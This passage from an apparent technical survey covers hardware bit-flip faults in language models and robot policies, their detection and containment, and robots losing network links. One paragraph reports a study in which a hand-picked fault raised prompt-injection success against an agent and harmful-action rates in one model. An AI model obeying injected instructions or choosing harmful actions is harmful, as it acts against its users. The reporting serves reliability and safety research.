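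The limit on INT8 errors applies only to the stored integers. Their scales are usually floating-point numbers, and chips sum the products of 8-bit integers in wider registers. The accelerator Xie and colleagues designed uses 24 bits for these sums. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most about 16,000, while a flip in the top bit of a 24-bit sum changes it by 8.4 million.

### How many wrong bits to expect

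The expected number of wrong bits is the number of weights times the bits per weight times the bit error rate (BER), the fraction of bits that are wrong when read. An INT8 model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma et al., 2026) tabulates typical BERs for four kinds of hardware. The last column below is each BER multiplied by 6.4 × 10¹⁰.

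| Hardware | BER, from Wen and colleagues | Expected wrong bits in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with ECC | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 0.064 to 0.64 |
| On-chip memory at normal voltage | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 to 640 |
| On-chip memory at reduced voltage | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 640 to 6,400 |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 64,000 to 640,000 |

An expected value of 0.064 means that about one copy of the model in 16 contains a wrong bit. The rows for on-chip memory should be read differently, because that memory holds only a small part of a large model at a time. The accelerator in *CREATE* has 71 MB of on-chip memory, and the model takes up 8 GB. The weights pass through in portions as the model runs, so these rows count all the errors encountered during the run, and the 640 flips are not all in memory at once.

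The range for normal voltage is the only one in the table without a reference. Its upper end, 10⁻⁸, looks high because those 71 MB would then contain about six wrong bits at any moment. The table also has no row for the ordinary low-power memory that holds the weights in a phone or a robot's computer, though an edge designer would want that figure most.

### From faulty reasoning to gibberish

Wen and colleagues then measured the effects of errors at these rates using LLMEI, a tool they built to flip random bits in a model's weights. They varied the BER from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. They tested mathematics with problems from AIME 2024, a competition for school students, on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion weights. They tested programming with LiveCodeBench, on both base and instruction-tuned versions of models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder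 and Llama families. They ran each setting ten times and averaged the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The experiments took 3,200 GPU-hours.

The researchers call all the corrupted answers hallucinations and sort them into four types:

- Logical corruption: fluent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Language drift: grammatical text that mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
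- Premature termination: an answer that stops before the reasoning is complete.
- Token corruption: repeated or malformed fragments that aren't language at all.

In mathematics, logical corruption dominated at the lowest error rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. Programming had almost no intermediate stage. Logical corruption dominated up to a BER of 10⁻⁹, and beyond that every corrupted output showed token corruption. A user of an offline assistant would notice gibberish at once, but might well believe a fluent answer with one wrong step.

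LLMEI's worked example uses 32-bit floating-point weights, each with one top exponent bit. On average, a model with 7 billion weights would have 0.7 flips in those bits at a BER of 10⁻¹⁰ and seven at 10⁻⁹, which suggests that collapse begins roughly when a flip first makes a weight enormous. The integers in an INT8 model have no exponent bits, so these thresholds probably don't apply to it.

At the lowest bit-flip rate, 10⁻¹², even a model with 8 billion 32-bit weights would have only 0.26 expected flips per trial, so no bit changed in at least three-quarters of trials. Many of the logical errors at that rate are probably mistakes the models would have made anyway. Wen and colleagues plausibly attribute the sudden collapse in programming performance to the strict rules of code, but they used different models for the two tasks, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the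 model.

They also injected errors into one component at a time. The attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, were the most sensitive. Both went quickly from logical corruption to token corruption at BERs between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸. The output layer, which scores every possible next token, degraded more gradually. The embedding table, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, was the least sensitive. Size explains part of the difference, since MLP layers typically hold over 60% of the weights and receive most of the flips at any given BER. The embedding table is also less exposed because a flip in the entry for a token that never appears in the input has no effect.

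### One flip at a time

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used their tool LLMFI to flip one bit per run, either in a weight (a memory fault) or in an intermediate result (a computation fault). The tool can flip the bit at a chosen stage of the model's work. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek LLM 7B and Gemma 7B in float16 on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, mathematics and code, with ten injections per question. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 on tasks where the model writes out a solution.

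The damage depended heavily on when the fault struck. On a multiple-choice question, the first token is usually the answer, so later faults hardly mattered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a computation fault during the first token lowered Phi's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.4%, but a memory fault at that stage lowered it only to 83.1%. When answers were long, memory faults did more harm than computation faults, because the wrong weight went on affecting every later token. When the fault struck while the model was reading a programming task from the HumanEval benchmark, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% for computation faults and to 38.2% for memory faults.

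The position of the bit mattered even more. Phi scored 62.8% on BoolQ with a flip in the top exponent bit, and between 80.5% and 92.9% with flips in other positions. Some of those scores are above the fault-free score of 84.0%, so the figures for individual bits must be noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 18 points. Huang and colleagues rank number formats by how well models recover, with quantised integers best, then float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16, which is the order we would expect from the worked example.

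INT8 models can still fail badly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials with OPT-125M, a small language model, at a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 200,000 wrong bits per trial across the roughly 85 million weights in the affected layers. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, stayed near normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. A single bit caused some of these collapses, and an attacker could deliberately target such a bit in a robot's model as well as in a language model.

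Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight, an error that ordinary ECC can't repair. Phi averaged 61.9% over the 13 tasks with double flips and 64.0% with single flips. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were less sensitive to memory faults because many flips landed in idle weights. On ARC, a set of science questions, a weight flip during prompt processing lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points and that of the ordinary version by 1.4. The most vulnerable part is the router that selects the experts. It makes up less than 0.1% of the weights, but one error there can send a token to the wrong experts.

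### Faults in the instructions of a GPU

A program on a GPU also computes memory addresses and loop counters, and a fault can corrupt those too. Chai and colleagues therefore injected faults into machine instructions while an Nvidia A100 ran six small models, two each from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They classified each outcome as masked (the output stayed the same), silent data corruption (at least one token changed without warning) or a detected unrecoverable error (usually a crash).

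Averaged over the models, 21.7% of runs with one fault ended in a crash or a changed output, compared with 85.6% of runs with eight faults. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either outcome, eight faults would do so in 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%, of runs. The faults therefore seem to act almost independently, which makes it easier to estimate the effect of a higher error rate.

Over 90% of the crashes were caused by errors such as using an address outside the program's memory or referring to a nonexistent register. Of 200 silent errors that the researchers traced, 89% were numerical, and the rest came from reading or writing the wrong place in memory. In one case, a flip in bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number, turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in that bit caused silent errors in 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2, while flips in the low-order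 bits caused them in less than 1% of runs with every model.

### Why the level of injection changes the answer

A single bit flip lowered the accuracy of the models in LLMFI by a few points, but it disrupted more than a fifth of Chai and colleagues' runs on the A100. Crashes in the A100 runs explain much of the difference. LLMFI changes only weights and intermediate results, and a wrong weight never makes a program access an invalid address. The A100 figure is also higher because Chai and colleagues count any changed token as an error, even if the final answer is still correct.

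The level of injection also affects which component looks weakest. Chai and colleagues considered only faults that had already changed a component's output, and measured how often the model's final output then changed too. The output layer was the most vulnerable by that measure, at over 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 3% to 6% for attention and MLP layers. Wen and colleagues found it only moderately sensitive. The two results are compatible because the output layer receives fewer random flips than the much larger MLP layers, but no later layer can dampen an error that occurs there. Huang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy suffered most when faults hit the last three or four blocks of a model. It is less clear where the weak layers are, though, because Chai and colleagues found that the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B was its most vulnerable.

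Model size causes a similar confusion. Chai and colleagues report that the larger model in each family had fewer visible failures per fault, while Wen and colleagues found that some larger models began to degrade at lower BERs. Both can be true because, at a fixed BER, a model with five times as many weights gets five times as many flips. Each flip can be less likely to cause a failure in the larger model, yet that model can still begin to degrade at a lower BER.

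More detailed simulations are slower, which limits what they can test. Injecting faults into instructions is so slow that Chai and colleagues tested single examples, chosen because the model normally got them right. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of logic gates. This took over three million simulator-hours for 63 small test programs, so simulating a whole language model would have been impractical. The team simulated permanent defects, in which a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1, and examined the values that reached memory.

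About half of the corrupted values were zero. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number", which software checks catch most easily. Among the remaining wrong values, single-bit flips never made up more than 40%, and exponent bits flipped least often. A standard test that flips one random bit would therefore produce too many enormous values for this kind of fault. It would also corrupt too few values at once, because a fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing blocks.

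Low voltage produces nearly the opposite pattern. In circuit simulations by Xie and colleagues, the high bits of a sum failed most often because carried digits take the longest to reach them. No single fault model fits every cause, so tests for a robot that will run at low voltage should include timing errors, and tests for ageing chips should include stuck circuits.

### Plans, actions and safety behaviour

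A robot's model often runs in a loop, where later steps can repair an earlier mistake or make it worse. Xie and colleagues tested this in the video game Minecraft with a language model that plans subtasks and a smaller model that controls each movement. They used INT8 and flipped bits in the results of matrix multiplications. The planner's success rate fell sharply near a bit error rate (BER) of 2 × 10⁻⁸, while the controller tolerated rates up to about 10⁻⁴, 5,000 times higher.

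One reason is that a single bad plan misdirects hundreds of actions, whereas the controller gets another chance at the next step. The other is that a few values inside a large language model are far larger than the rest. The model rescales each layer's values by their average and spread, and one large error distorts both. In an example from the planner, a fault moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. A VLA is built on a large language model, like the planner, but issues new commands all the time, like the controller. The Minecraft results don't show which feature matters more.

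Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, had language models carry out whole tasks with software tools after flipping two bits in one random weight. On a benchmark of smart-home commands, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and the model produced 51% more output, mostly because it sometimes repeated one token until it reached its output limit. In a separate multi-turn test, agents never recovered from such repetition. They recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed commands, depending on the model, by noticing that nothing had happened or by checking the command's format.

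No published study appears to have measured how often a model refuses dangerous requests under random hardware faults. The nearest evidence comes from two safety tests by Rubey and colleagues. One hid an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent was reading. Random faults changed the share of successful attacks by less than two percentage points in all three models. The researchers then took a fault that had made an attack succeed and ran the full test on Qwen3.6-27B with that same fault. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31%, and 92% of the time on tasks in the messaging app Slack, up from 57%. The model's ordinary performance didn't suffer, so testing that alone would have missed the problem. This fault was hand-picked, however, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

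The other test put models in situations where they could choose to act harmfully. The rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly in the other two models. The fault-free percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, which suggests that they come from few distinct scenarios. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation.

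### From servers to edge devices

All these experiments on language models used software to simulate the faults, and the three studies of soft errors ran on server hardware. Some of their results should carry over to edge devices. According to *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025), Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin has an Ampere-generation GPU, like the A100, so a corrupted instruction may well have similar effects on both. But the Jetson's main processor and GPU share one pool of low-power memory, and measurements of a server's separate GPU memory don't show how often bits flip in that shared memory. Edge models also often use 8-bit or 4-bit weights, while most of the evidence comes from floating-point models.

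*One Bit-flip Away from Collapse* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reviews accidental and deliberate bit flips on edge accelerators, but field error rates for such devices remain scarce. The figures from ByteDance, Meta and Delta all come from data centres, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low for edge devices. A household robot may run hotter and at a lower voltage than a server, but it spends much of the day idle, which should slow the wear that ByteDance's vendor described. At the rate that Lei and colleagues observed, 100,000 robots each computing for eight hours a day would have one incident of silent data corruption about every two and a half days. The real rate could be far higher or lower, and a manufacturer could estimate it more precisely by having idle robots repeat a fixed calculation and report any answer that differs.

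## Detecting and containing hardware faults

A robot maker who buys a finished computer can't change its memory or arithmetic circuits, so error-correcting memory has to come from the chip maker. The robot maker can still write software that repeats a calculation or checks the model's weights. Researchers have measured these protections on language models and VLAs mostly with server GPUs or simulated chips, and none appears to have used a physical edge device. The closest work is *CREATE*, in which Xie and colleagues simulated a chip for robots.

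### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits next to the data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the groups overlap. For example, four data bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, might have three check bits: P covers *a*, *b* and *d*; Q covers *a*, *c* and *d*; and S covers *b*, *c* and *d*. If *a* flips, the P and Q checks fail but S passes. Only *a* is covered by P and Q but not S, so the memory controller flips it back.

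If *a* and *b* both flip, the two changes cancel in check P, while checks Q and S fail. An error in *c* produces the same pattern, so the controller would wrongly flip *c* as well. An extra parity check over the whole word prevents this. One flip changes whether the number of 1s in the word is odd or even, but two flips don't, so the controller can recognize a double error and report it instead of changing a third bit.

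Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) states that GPU memory has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%. The code that vendors often prefer corrects any single flip and detects any double flip and about 99.6% of larger errors. If the check bits had to be stored in a Jetson Orin NX's 16 GB of memory, they would take up about 1 GB.

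Multi-bit errors are more common than they would be if bits flipped independently, because one faulty driver circuit can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits. When Ko and colleagues simulated current server memory, ECC repaired only 0.003% of these 32-bit errors but detected nearly all the rest. An error that ECC detects but can't repair may stop the program. Meta counted 72 such interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 34 GPU-years.

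RangeGuard uses the same 16 check bits to protect the approximate size of each number instead of its individual bits. It sorts all possible values into a few ranges, 16 in one version, and the check bits protect only the range numbers. If a value has moved to a different range by the time the chip reads it, the controller replaces it with a typical value from the original range. It does not correct errors that leave a value in its original range. In simulations, Llama 3.2 1B kept close to its normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, while the unprotected model began to fail at around 10⁻¹⁰. The extra delay lowered a simulated GPU's throughput by 0.008%. Program code must be exact, so the controller would keep ordinary ECC for that part of memory.

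Neither kind of ECC helps when an arithmetic circuit makes a mistake, because the memory then stores the wrong result with matching check bits.

### Repeating the calculation and voting

The simplest way to catch arithmetic errors is to compute everything twice and compare the results. A difference reveals a fault but not which result is wrong, so the system has to compute again. With three copies, a voter can output the majority result.

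Suppose each copy is right with probability *r*, independently of the others. All three are right with probability *r*³. Exactly two are right with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), because any of the three could be the wrong one. The vote succeeds in both cases, so its reliability is

*R* = *r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³.

The gain over a single copy is

*R* − *r* = *r*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1).

If three copies of a module fail independently and each gives the correct result with probability *r*, a majority vote among them is correct with probability *R* = 3*r*² − 2*r*³. For *r* between 0 and 1, *R* is higher than *r* only if *r* is above one half. With *r* = 0.99, *R* is 0.9997, so wrong results fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000. With *r* = 0.4, *R* is 0.352, so voting makes wrong results more common. The formula also assumes that the voter itself never fails.

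It matters just as much that the copies fail independently. If half of that 1 in 100 came from voltage dips that corrupted all three copies at once, voting would reduce wrong results only to about 1 in 200. And if the model gives the wrong result for an unusual glass, three fault-free copies will all give that same wrong result.

Triplication takes about three times the energy, plus three times the circuitry or three times the time. On the simulated chip in *CREATE*, even duplication at least doubled the resources needed. *SpareTrain* reduced the overhead of duplication to 3–14% when training language models on up to 32 server GPUs. It used idle GPU time and reused some intermediate results that a memory-saving technique already recomputes during training. A model that is only answering questions has no such recomputation to reuse.

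Huang and colleagues compute only the first token of an answer twice, which strongly influences the rest. If the two results differ, the software discards the attempt and starts again. On server GPUs, this caught 82.2% of the calculation faults that would have reduced accuracy, and the first token arrived 3.37% later. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache. Both computations read the same cache, so they produced the same wrong token.

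### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and software or hardware can check a product without repeating the multiplication. For example, if a chip multiplies *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by *B* gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these gives 41 and 93, which must equal the row sums. Now suppose a bit flip turns the 50 into 58:

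| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 2 are both 8 too high. The wrong entry lies where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores it.

Checksums can miss a weight that was wrong before the calculation began. If a memory fault had changed the 8 in *B* to a 9, the product and the expected column sums would both use the 9 and agree. Row sums saved when the developer installed the model would reveal the change. Errors can also cancel each other, especially in versions that check only rows or only columns to save computation. Floating-point rounding makes even correct sums differ slightly, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss errors smaller than that.

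Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ products, while each set of expected sums takes about *n*² operations, or a thousandth of the work when *n* = 1,000. But at low voltage, errors are so frequent that recomputing after every mismatch can take more work than the checks. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recompute only when a product contains too many large errors. They simulated an accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, and lowered its voltage while it ran part of the attention mechanism in OPT-1.3B, a small language model. Perplexity rose by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The added circuits took up 1.42% of the chip's area and 1.79% of its power, and the method used 23% less energy than earlier protections. The saving was only about 3% for layers whose output goes straight into normalisation, which spreads an error widely.

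ReaLM covers products of two matrices but leaves out the matrix-by-vector products that dominate when a model generates tokens for one user at a time, as in an offline voice assistant. Software can check these products too by multiplying the input vector by the saved row sums of the weights and comparing the result with the sum of the outputs. This checksum takes *n* multiplications, compared with *n*² for the full product, but it can't locate the error it detects.

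Attention needs a different check because it includes softmax, a non-linear step that ordinary checksums can't verify. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum for the whole attention computation. It adds 5.3% to the area of an attention accelerator and less than 1.9% to its energy use. *FT-Transformer* (2025) checks some of the computation only for values outside an expected range, which saves time and memory.

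A developer can also leave the less sensitive layers unchecked. Huang and colleagues protected only layers whose output is no wider than their input. These account for about 31% of the matrix work, and protecting them prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. They estimated the overhead by counting operations, but the real delay may be longer because checksums read extra data and memory access already limits speed when a model generates text.

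### Limits on activation values

Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A developer can run the model on sample inputs, record the smallest and largest activation in each layer, and later replace any value outside that range with zero or the nearest limit. In an example from *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a fault turns a 1 into a 9, which is out of range, so the software sets it to 0, reducing the error from 8 to 1. Sun and colleagues protected only the critical layers of seven language models and cut silent data corruption by 92.92%, with an average overhead of 3.42%.

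Limits work well against the worst floating-point errors, which are flips in the top exponent bit. In bfloat16, such a flip turns an activation of 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, and any sensible limit will catch it. But other single flips can turn 0.5 into −0.5, 0.75 or 1, which all look like normal activations. Flipping one fraction bit never changes a number by more than half its size.

Many of these small errors are harmless. Ko and colleagues found that flips in sign and fraction bits had little effect on Llama 3.2 1B until the bit error rate reached 10⁻⁵. In *CREATE*, however, errors within the normal range still distorted the normalisation steps in a Minecraft agent's planner, even with limits in place. Without protection, the agent almost always failed at 0.75 volts (the normal voltage is 0.9). Limits alone raised its success rate to 71% of normal, averaged over eight tasks.

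Xie and colleagues therefore also rotated the planner's weights, multiplying them in advance by a matrix that spreads unusually large activations over many positions. With 64 positions, a single activation of 10 becomes 64 activations of size 1.25. The next layer's weights reverse the rotation, so the fault-free output stays the same. Without such large values, normalisation is less fragile and the limits can be tighter. Limits and rotation together restored 97% of normal success. The limiting circuits use 0.08% of the chip's area and 0.10% of its power, and rotation adds no overhead while the model runs.

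In simulated robot tasks with OpenVLA and another VLA, RoboFlamingo, both methods also allowed a lower voltage, which cut the energy used for computation by 50.7% on average without making the robots less successful. This result shows how much energy the protection can save, but not how often it would prevent a failure at normal voltage.

Models that run entirely on 8-bit integers already clip each layer's output to its usual range, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that extra limits did not protect them further. The planner in *CREATE* probably benefited from them because quantised language models often keep some layers' outputs in floating point, where nothing clips them.

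Huang and colleagues tested whether INT8 alone protects against faults by converting one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini from float16. When a calculation fault occurred during the first token, the conversion raised accuracy on BoolQ from 79.35% to 81.74%. Without a fault, it lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 82.93%. On those figures, the conversion improves overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 31% of answers, which is far more than a robot owner would accept.

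### Checking and reloading the weights

A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later answer, so it makes sense to check for flips regularly. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects changes by running a fixed test prompt through the model and comparing the numbers in its final layer with a saved reference. This detected over 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips. With a 200-token test prompt, the check added between about 1% and 7.7% to the running time, depending on the model. The method is meant partly for edge devices, but the tests used an A100 server GPU.

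The test misses bit flips that don't change the output for the test prompt, and temporary calculation errors that spoil a user's answer but are gone when the test runs. Tahmasivand and colleagues run the test after every prompt and hold back the answer until the model passes. A voice assistant could do the same, but a robot that issues ten commands a second would have to check between tasks. If it checked once an hour, a corrupted weight would stay in use for half an hour on average.

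When the test fails, LM-Fix first clears the cache. If the fault is still there, it compares each layer's output with a reference to find the damaged layer, narrows the search to particular rows and columns of weights, and solves a set of linear equations to recover the original bits. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. The reference data take up memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, or roughly 60 to 165 MB for a 3.3 GB model. If bit flips keep recurring, LM-Fix alerts an administrator, because a permanent memory fault requires replacing the part.

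Reloading the whole model is slower but simpler. It requires no reference data in memory and removes any number of bit flips, as long as the copy in storage is intact. The software can check that copy by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file, with the one the developer published.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a counter, often in a separate circuit, that restarts the computer unless the software resets the counter in time. It catches crashes and freezes, including those caused by a corrupted memory address. If the household robot normally issues a command every 100 milliseconds, its designer might set the timer to 300 milliseconds.

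A watchdog can't catch a wrong command that arrives on time. It can also miss a frozen model if a background routine keeps resetting the timer. It's safer to reset the timer only after the model produces a new, valid command. That would also catch a model that repeats one token indefinitely, as some did in the fault tests by Rubey and colleagues, because it produces no command even though the program is still running.

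The timer uses almost no memory or energy. The restart is a bigger drawback, because the robot can't use the model until it has loaded again. If the time limit is too short, a processor slowed by heat will trigger needless restarts. After a permanent fault, the computer may restart repeatedly.

### Dividing a network between accelerators

Some edge devices have more than one accelerator, and a designer can choose which one runs each layer of a neural network. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) account for the effect of faults in that choice. They tested five image classifiers on computer models of two accelerators: Eyeriss, designed to save energy, and SIMBA, designed for speed.

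The method injects faults into one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. It marks the two or three most sensitive layers as critical. A genetic algorithm then searches for ways to divide the network that keep delay, energy use and expected accuracy loss low. It starts with 60 divisions, combines and alters them over 60 generations, and tests the critical layers most often.

The main baseline, CNNParted, accounts for only delay and energy. Without faults, the five classifiers averaged about 80% accuracy on 512 images. When one bit flipped in each of a random 10% of the weights or activations, accuracy averaged 47.49% with CNNParted's divisions and 57.30% with RAPID-DNN's, a gain of 9.81 percentage points. Most of that gain came from accounting for faults at all, since a second baseline that did so but treated every layer as equally sensitive reached 55.03%.

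On average, delay rose by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%. Debnath and colleagues calculated these averages from totals across the five networks, so the slowest network, VGG16, counts most. Weighting the networks equally gives average increases of about 5.5% for delay and 4.8% for energy. SqueezeNet's delay rose by 14.8%.

The fault rate in this test is about 600 times the highest rate that Wen and colleagues list for hardware exposed to radiation. Both accelerators use 16-bit numbers, so one flipped bit in every ten numbers is a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻³. When 1% of the numbers were faulty, which is still about 60 times the highest listed rate, the gain was only 0.48 to 1.26 points.

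It is also unclear why moving a layer should help, because the study doesn't give a separate fault rate for each accelerator. If both corrupted numbers equally often, a sensitive layer would be just as exposed on either one. To use the method, a designer would first have to measure each accelerator's error rate.

RAPID-DNN excludes deliberate attacks and permanent failures. If one of the two accelerators fails permanently, its layers can't run, and the classifier stops working unless the device can move them to the other accelerator.

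## What happens when the connection fails

A household robot whose model runs on a server stops when the Wi-Fi drops, even if its memory chips are flawless. The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and how quickly the task needs a response. Someone chatting with an assistant can wait ten seconds, but a moving robot arm needs its next action within a fraction of a second.

### Delay, loss and outage

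According to The Next Web, making a decision in the cloud involves capturing an image, encoding it, sending it, running the model, sending back the result and decoding it. Running the model on the robot leaves only the time needed to capture the image and run the model. A faster chip on the server can make up for the time the extra steps take, as long as the network is predictable.

Often the connection doesn't fail outright, but its delay varies, which engineers call jitter. A designer can plan for a steady delay of 50 milliseconds more easily than for one that jumps between 5 and 200. Pohland and colleagues measured Wi-Fi delays of a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. Sharing a server also adds jitter. When a mapping program ran on the same GPU as the model that controlled a robot's arms, the arm model took 75% or 230% longer to respond, depending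 on how the GPU divided its time.

Networks also lose packets, the small pieces into which they split data. Most software sends a lost packet again, so the user notices only a delay. Live video often skips this step to avoid the delay, so the picture arrives damaged. Pohland and colleagues made sure their compressed video lost no packets, so their results don't cover images damaged by packet loss.

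No data gets through during a disconnection. It makes sense to call a disconnection short if the device can keep working with what it already has, and long if it can't. By that standard, a one-second disconnection can be long for a robot, though someone using a chat might not notice it.

| Failure | Chat session on a server | Robot whose model is on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Steady delay | Replies start later | Actions respond to an older view of the scene |
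| Variation in delay | Text arrives in bursts | Some actions arrive after the robot has run out of earlier ones |
| Packet loss | Usually looks like extra delay | Damaged images, or extra delay if the software resends them |
| Short disconnection | A reply stops halfway and resumes later | The robot works through its stored actions |
| Long outage | No replies, unless the device has its own model | No new actions, unless the robot has its own model |

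### A conversation cut short

During a chat, the server usually holds the text of the conversation and the KV cache built from it. If both survive the disconnection, the chat carries on where it stopped. If the server has cleared the cache to free memory, the model has to process the whole conversation again, which takes longer but loses no information. Losing the text is worse, because the model can no longer use what the user said earlier.

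An outage may also force the app to switch to a model on the device. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, explain that this model needs the earlier dialogue and must build its own cache from it. If only the server has the dialogue, the device can't fetch it during the outage, so the app should keep a copy on the device.

Rebuilding the cache is slow on a small computer. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that a model with 1.5 billion weights processed its input at 58 tokens a second, one with 3 billion at 28, and one with 7 billion at 11. At these speeds, the 3-billion-weight model would take about 107 seconds to process a 3,000-token conversation before producing its first word, and the largest model would take about four and a half minutes. The device could avoid the wait by processing each turn while the link still works, but this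 would use battery power every day to prepare for a rare outage.

Assistants that act for the user may also repeat an action when the connection fails. Suppose one orders a taxi and the link drops before the confirmation arrives. The phone can't determine whether the network lost the order or only the confirmation, and sending the order again may bring two taxis. If the app gives each order a unique number, the taxi company's server can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

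### Half a second of actions

A robot policy, the model that chooses a robot's actions, often sends several actions at once in a batch called a chunk. The robot stores the chunk and carries it out while the server computes the next one.

In this illustrative example, each chunk holds ten actions and lasts 0.5 seconds. The robot sends an image to request a new chunk, which arrives 0.1 seconds later and replaces whatever is left of the old one. The robot requests another chunk as soon as one arrives, so it normally has between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds of actions stored.

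Suppose the link fails at the worst moment, just before a chunk arrives, when 0.4 seconds of actions remain. If the link returns after 0.3 seconds, the robot sends a fresh image and gets a new chunk 0.1 seconds later, just as the stored actions run out, so it keeps moving without a break. If the link is down for 2 seconds, the new chunk arrives after 2.1 seconds. By then the robot has had no instructions for 1.7 seconds and, at 20 actions a second, has missed 34 actions.

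In general, the robot can keep acting through an interruption if its stored actions last at least as long as the interruption plus the time needed to get a new chunk. It therefore matters when the robot requests that chunk. If it waited until only 0.2 seconds of actions were left to save bandwidth, even the 0.3-second interruption could leave it without instructions for 0.2 seconds.

Longer chunks of actions would keep the robot moving through longer interruptions, but it would be acting on an older image. With three-second chunks, it could keep working through the 2-second outage, but if a glass moved during that time, it could close its gripper in the wrong place. Once the actions run out, the robot needs a safe way to stop or a simpler onboard model to take over.

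A slow processor can exhaust the store of actions just as a slow network can. Pohland and colleagues had two small robot arms pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The policy, π0.5, produced chunks of 50 actions, and the arms used 20 of them before moving to the next chunk. An A100 server GPU generated a chunk in about 60 milliseconds, while a Jetson AGX Orin took 440. With the Orin, the arms ran out of actions, moved jerkily and succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 80% with the A100.

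Some policies tolerate more delay. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) presents CE-VLA, which keeps image encoding and action generation near the robot and runs the model's 7-billion-parameter core elsewhere. In a small trial, a robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. In half the attempts, the target moved by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching.

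| Added round-trip delay | CE-VLA, still target | CE-VLA, moving target | VLASH (rival method), still target | VLASH, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 400 ms | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 1,000 ms | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish eight successes from nine, but the gap at 1,000 milliseconds is clear. CE-VLA probably copes better because the part near the robot still receives fresh images. But the trial only delayed the messages. In an outage, the local part would get nothing new from the core, and it is unknown how long it could continue. The local part also ran on a desktop graphics card, which few robots carry.

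### On the robot or on a server

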